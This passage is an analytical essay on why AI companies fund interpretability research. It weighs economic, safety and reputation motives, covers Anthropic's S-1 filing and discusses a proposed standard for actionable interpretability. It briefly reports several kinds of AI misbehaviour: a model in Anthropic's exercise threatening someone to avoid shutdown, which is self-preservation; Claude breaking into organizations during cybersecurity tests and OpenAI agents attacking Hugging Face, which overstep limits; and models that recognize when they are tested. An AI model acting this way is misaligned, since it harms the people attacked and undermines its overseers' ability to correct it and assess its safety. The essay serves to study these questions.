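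Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi (2018) offer the theory least favorable to the programs. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, they found that publishing by company scientists declined across a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. The value attributed to the firms' scientific research also fell, while the value attributed to their patents held steady. Large firms still wanted the products of science but were less willing to maintain the capacity to do it. If the same pattern holds for interpretability, the companies will shift toward applications, publish less and get more of their science from universities and startups.

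Several events are consistent with the decline that Arora and his co-authors measured. Google DeepMind advertised for researchers in applied interpretability in early 2025 and announced its broader change of method that December. In 2026, a senior manager at OpenAI proposed buying the startup Goodfire, and OpenAI later agreed to host Goodfire's researchers. But Google DeepMind's second Gemma Scope collection was much larger than the first, and Anthropic published a long study inspired by neuroscience in 2026. The decline Arora and his co-authors measured took a quarter of a century, so a few years of evidence can't confirm that interpretability is following the same path.

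All four theories are better at explaining why a company might maintain a research team than at explaining which questions the team asks. A company interested only in profit could have assigned its interpretability researchers to study factual errors or the cost of running a model. The three teams have put much of their effort into deception, hidden goals and models that recognize when they are being tested. Customers benefit when a model has none of these faults, but few would have known to ask for research on them. Concern for safety explains this choice better than the economics does.

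### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, is useful evidence of how the company describes its obligations. American investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus like this one, whereas a company risks little by praising its own research in a blog post. The threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable risk.

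Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. That public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits the company to pay for research that earns shareholders nothing, but it doesn't single out interpretability or set an amount to spend. The 2021 version of the charter, quoted in Willison (2026), was no more specific and referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

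Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will find it hard to stop the research. A company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Chris Olah among the seven, and Contrary Research calls him the interpretability research lead. Olah's interest in the subject explains Anthropic's program more simply than any of the economic theories, and it accounts for the early start, which Rosenberg's theory doesn't. It can't explain why Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have programs, although his earlier work at Google and OpenAI helped establish the field at both companies.

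The filing gives less detail about money. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, describing a draft reviewed by Reuters, says that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The draft said the company had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety spending.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. At the average rate for the first half of the year, all the company's computing and infrastructure cost about $340 million a week. Even if research had used all of that, safety's share would have been about $21 million, excluding salaries, and interpretability is only one part of safety work. OpenAI had pledged a larger share, 20%, to the Superalignment team it later dissolved, so Anthropic's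 smaller but measured share may be worth more than that pledge.

Cash probably isn't what limits the program. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi quotes company figures that add up to $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Chips and experienced researchers are scarcer. An interpretability team that wants more computing power competes with teams that are training the next model or serving customers, and the 6% shows the result of that competition in one week.

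The draft prospectus also treats the problems that interpretability is meant to solve as risks to the business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* quotes a warning that misaligned systems could do large-scale harm "through opaque or unsteerable behaviour" and erode trust. Another passage calls models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic had investigated this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. The warnings fit both commercial and safety motives, since an investor could want such research to protect future sales and a safety researcher could want it to protect the public.

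Some of the language in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence about its motives. The Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages and noted a statement that Anthropic can't promise to achieve that purpose. Companies routinely include such disclaimers. Zvi thinks the filing makes Anthropic look more like a normal company than it is, by playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic emphasizes different motives to different audiences. Its sheet for business customers stressed control and compliance, while its research papers stress safety.

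Amodei gave a more revealing list around the time of the filing, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's record. He replied with decisions that he said had been good for safety and costly to the business. According to Zvi's summary, they include support for a California safety law, strict filters on biology questions that also block legitimate users, and a delay in releasing the Mythos models. Interpretability isn't on the list, but the system cards are, and they report audits of models' internals. Amodei had earlier described interpretability as a source of commercial advantage, so he may not regard it as a sacrifice.

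### Research as reputation

A skeptic could argue that the companies run these programs more for reputation than for safety or science. Interpretability papers cost an AI company relatively little and make it look careful, and few readers can check them. Recruits, customers and regulators may then trust the company more than its conduct deserves.

Interpretability is part of Anthropic's public image. The page announcing its share offering includes a standard description for search engines, in which Anthropic (2026) says it is working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

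Companies also sometimes design safety research with an audience in mind. In Anthropic's blackmail exercise, a model threatens someone to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers who had never thought about the risk. The exercise studied the model's behavior, not its internals, but it shows that a company can seek attention and safety through the same work, since policymakers who take a danger seriously may act on it.

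Defenders of the research can point to what the companies disclosed. Google DeepMind published the failure of its dictionaries and Gemini's strange outbursts in training, and Anthropic published the low success rate of its tracing method and the unflattering part of its Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment by what a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to. It adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". A company that mainly wanted to advertise its tools probably would not have written that.

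These disclosures should change a skeptic's mind somewhat. Suppose the skeptic thinks safety and reputation are equally likely to be a team's main motive, and guesses that a team working for safety would publish a failure 60% of the time and a team working for reputation 20% of the time. A published failure should then raise the skeptic's estimate that safety is the main motive from 50% to 75%. If both kinds of team would publish a success 90% of the time, a published success should leave the estimate at 50%.

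Some of these disclosures were more damaging than others, however. Google DeepMind's negative results cast doubt on a research method but did no harm to Gemini. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was reassuring overall. Anthropic's account of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests was more damaging, and the company published it even though the two organizations it had reached had noticed nothing. But OpenAI had disclosed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face days earlier, and Anthropic would have looked far worse if someone else had uncovered the break-ins later.

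Publishing failures also earns respect, particularly among researchers, so a defender of the reputation theory can say that candor is only a subtler kind of advertising. Because the theory explains flattering and unflattering papers equally well, publications alone can't test it. A company interested only in reputation would plausibly not do work that outsiders would never hear about, so such work is a better test. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before it had published the method, which suggests that it wanted the results for itself as well as for a paper.

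### Which observations separate the motives

Most of what the companies say and do in interpretability fits at least two motives. The table gives some examples and the explanation that each makes less likely.

| Observation | Motives it fits | Harder to explain by |
|---|---|---|
| A company calls its interpretability research safety work | Safety, commerce, reputation | None of them |
| Probes make monitoring much cheaper | Safety, commerce | Curiosity |
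| Researchers measure how many unrelated words Claude can hold in its J-space | Curiosity | Commerce |
| Google DeepMind publishes the failure of its own dictionaries | Curiosity, safety | Advertising |
| Golden Gate Claude runs inside Anthropic's main product | Reputation, commerce | Curiosity |
| Anthropic keeps its tools for Claude private | Commerce, prevention of misuse | A wish to help outside science above all |
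| Anthropic releases the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5, which did slightly worse on alignment tests | Commerce | Safety above all |

Amodei thought it was too early to require scans of models' internals. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to turn its lead in interpretability into a legal advantage, because it could have asked for a requirement that its competitors would struggle to meet. But a strict requirement would have been difficult for Anthropic too.

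Investment decisions have been weaker evidence of motive than their size suggests. Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire could reflect an interest in safety, goodwill toward a startup, or both. The proposal at OpenAI to buy Goodfire was far more serious, but it doesn't point to a single motive either, because after the attack on Hugging Face a better way to examine models would have protected the public as well as OpenAI's business and reputation.

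The motives would be easier to separate if they conflicted more often. The clearest evidence that safety was the motive would be a company delaying a profitable model because of something researchers found in the model's activations, even though behavioral tests had found no problem, but none of the cases includes such a decision. Curiosity would be clearest if a company kept funding work like the J-space study after its leaders had concluded that the work would help neither audits nor products. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits comes closest, but OpenAI still hopes it will eventually be useful.

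### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Motives are hard to read, so one alternative is to judge research by its effects. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Most of the twelve researchers work at universities, and one is at Google DeepMind. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

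They rate research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness measures how precisely a researcher specifies what to do. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions with code score high. Validation measures the evidence that the action works. A paper can score high on concreteness and low on validation, for example if it describes a precise change to training that nobody has tried.

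*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that researchers lack a strong incentive to make their work actionable, because conferences accept new methods without asking for an application and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work insufficiently actionable. The companion guide by the same researchers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), criticizes comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which it calls "grading on a curve." A useful method should also outperform simpler options such as prompting or further training, work on more than one model, and leave unrelated behavior unchanged.

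The Gemini probes do well by this standard because Google's engineers could install them and the team had compared them with a language model that read the prompts. The work tracing Claude's Russian replies back to faulty training examples also does well, because developers learned from it which data to correct. Google DeepMind's decision to cut back its research on dictionaries doesn't count by itself, because it was a decision about interpretability. Anthropic's bias study does well as a test of a concrete use for steering, but the method scores poorly on usefulness because its side effects were about as large as those of a prompt.

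Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude as concrete, validated work, which seems generous by their own definition. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after the audit and has never said it would have acted differently without one. The clearest later decision, to withhold some of Haiku 4.5's test scores, concerned what the company told the public rather than what it released. To rate an audit properly, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned before it saw the results, and companies rarely publish that.

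The proposal could also favor company research over academic research for reasons unrelated to quality. The companies that own powerful models make the most consequential decisions about them, and most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights. Orgad and colleagues recognize that outsiders often can't access the models that most need examination. A university group that develops a better auditing method may have to wait for a company to use it before anyone can say what decision it changed.

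The standard also does not distinguish safety from commerce. The guide counts the discovery of induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022, as a success because the designers of Mamba, a different kind of network, drew on it in 2024. Someone who wanted interpretability to make AI safer might see the more capable models that resulted as a drawback.

The same example shows that a score can depend on when the checklist is applied. An evaluator who used it in 2022 would have found no tested application in network design and might have scored the discovery low. Orgad and colleagues accept that nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful, and they don't ask every exploratory project for an immediate result. A company that adopted their standard would still have to decide how many years to wait before ending a project's funding over a low score.
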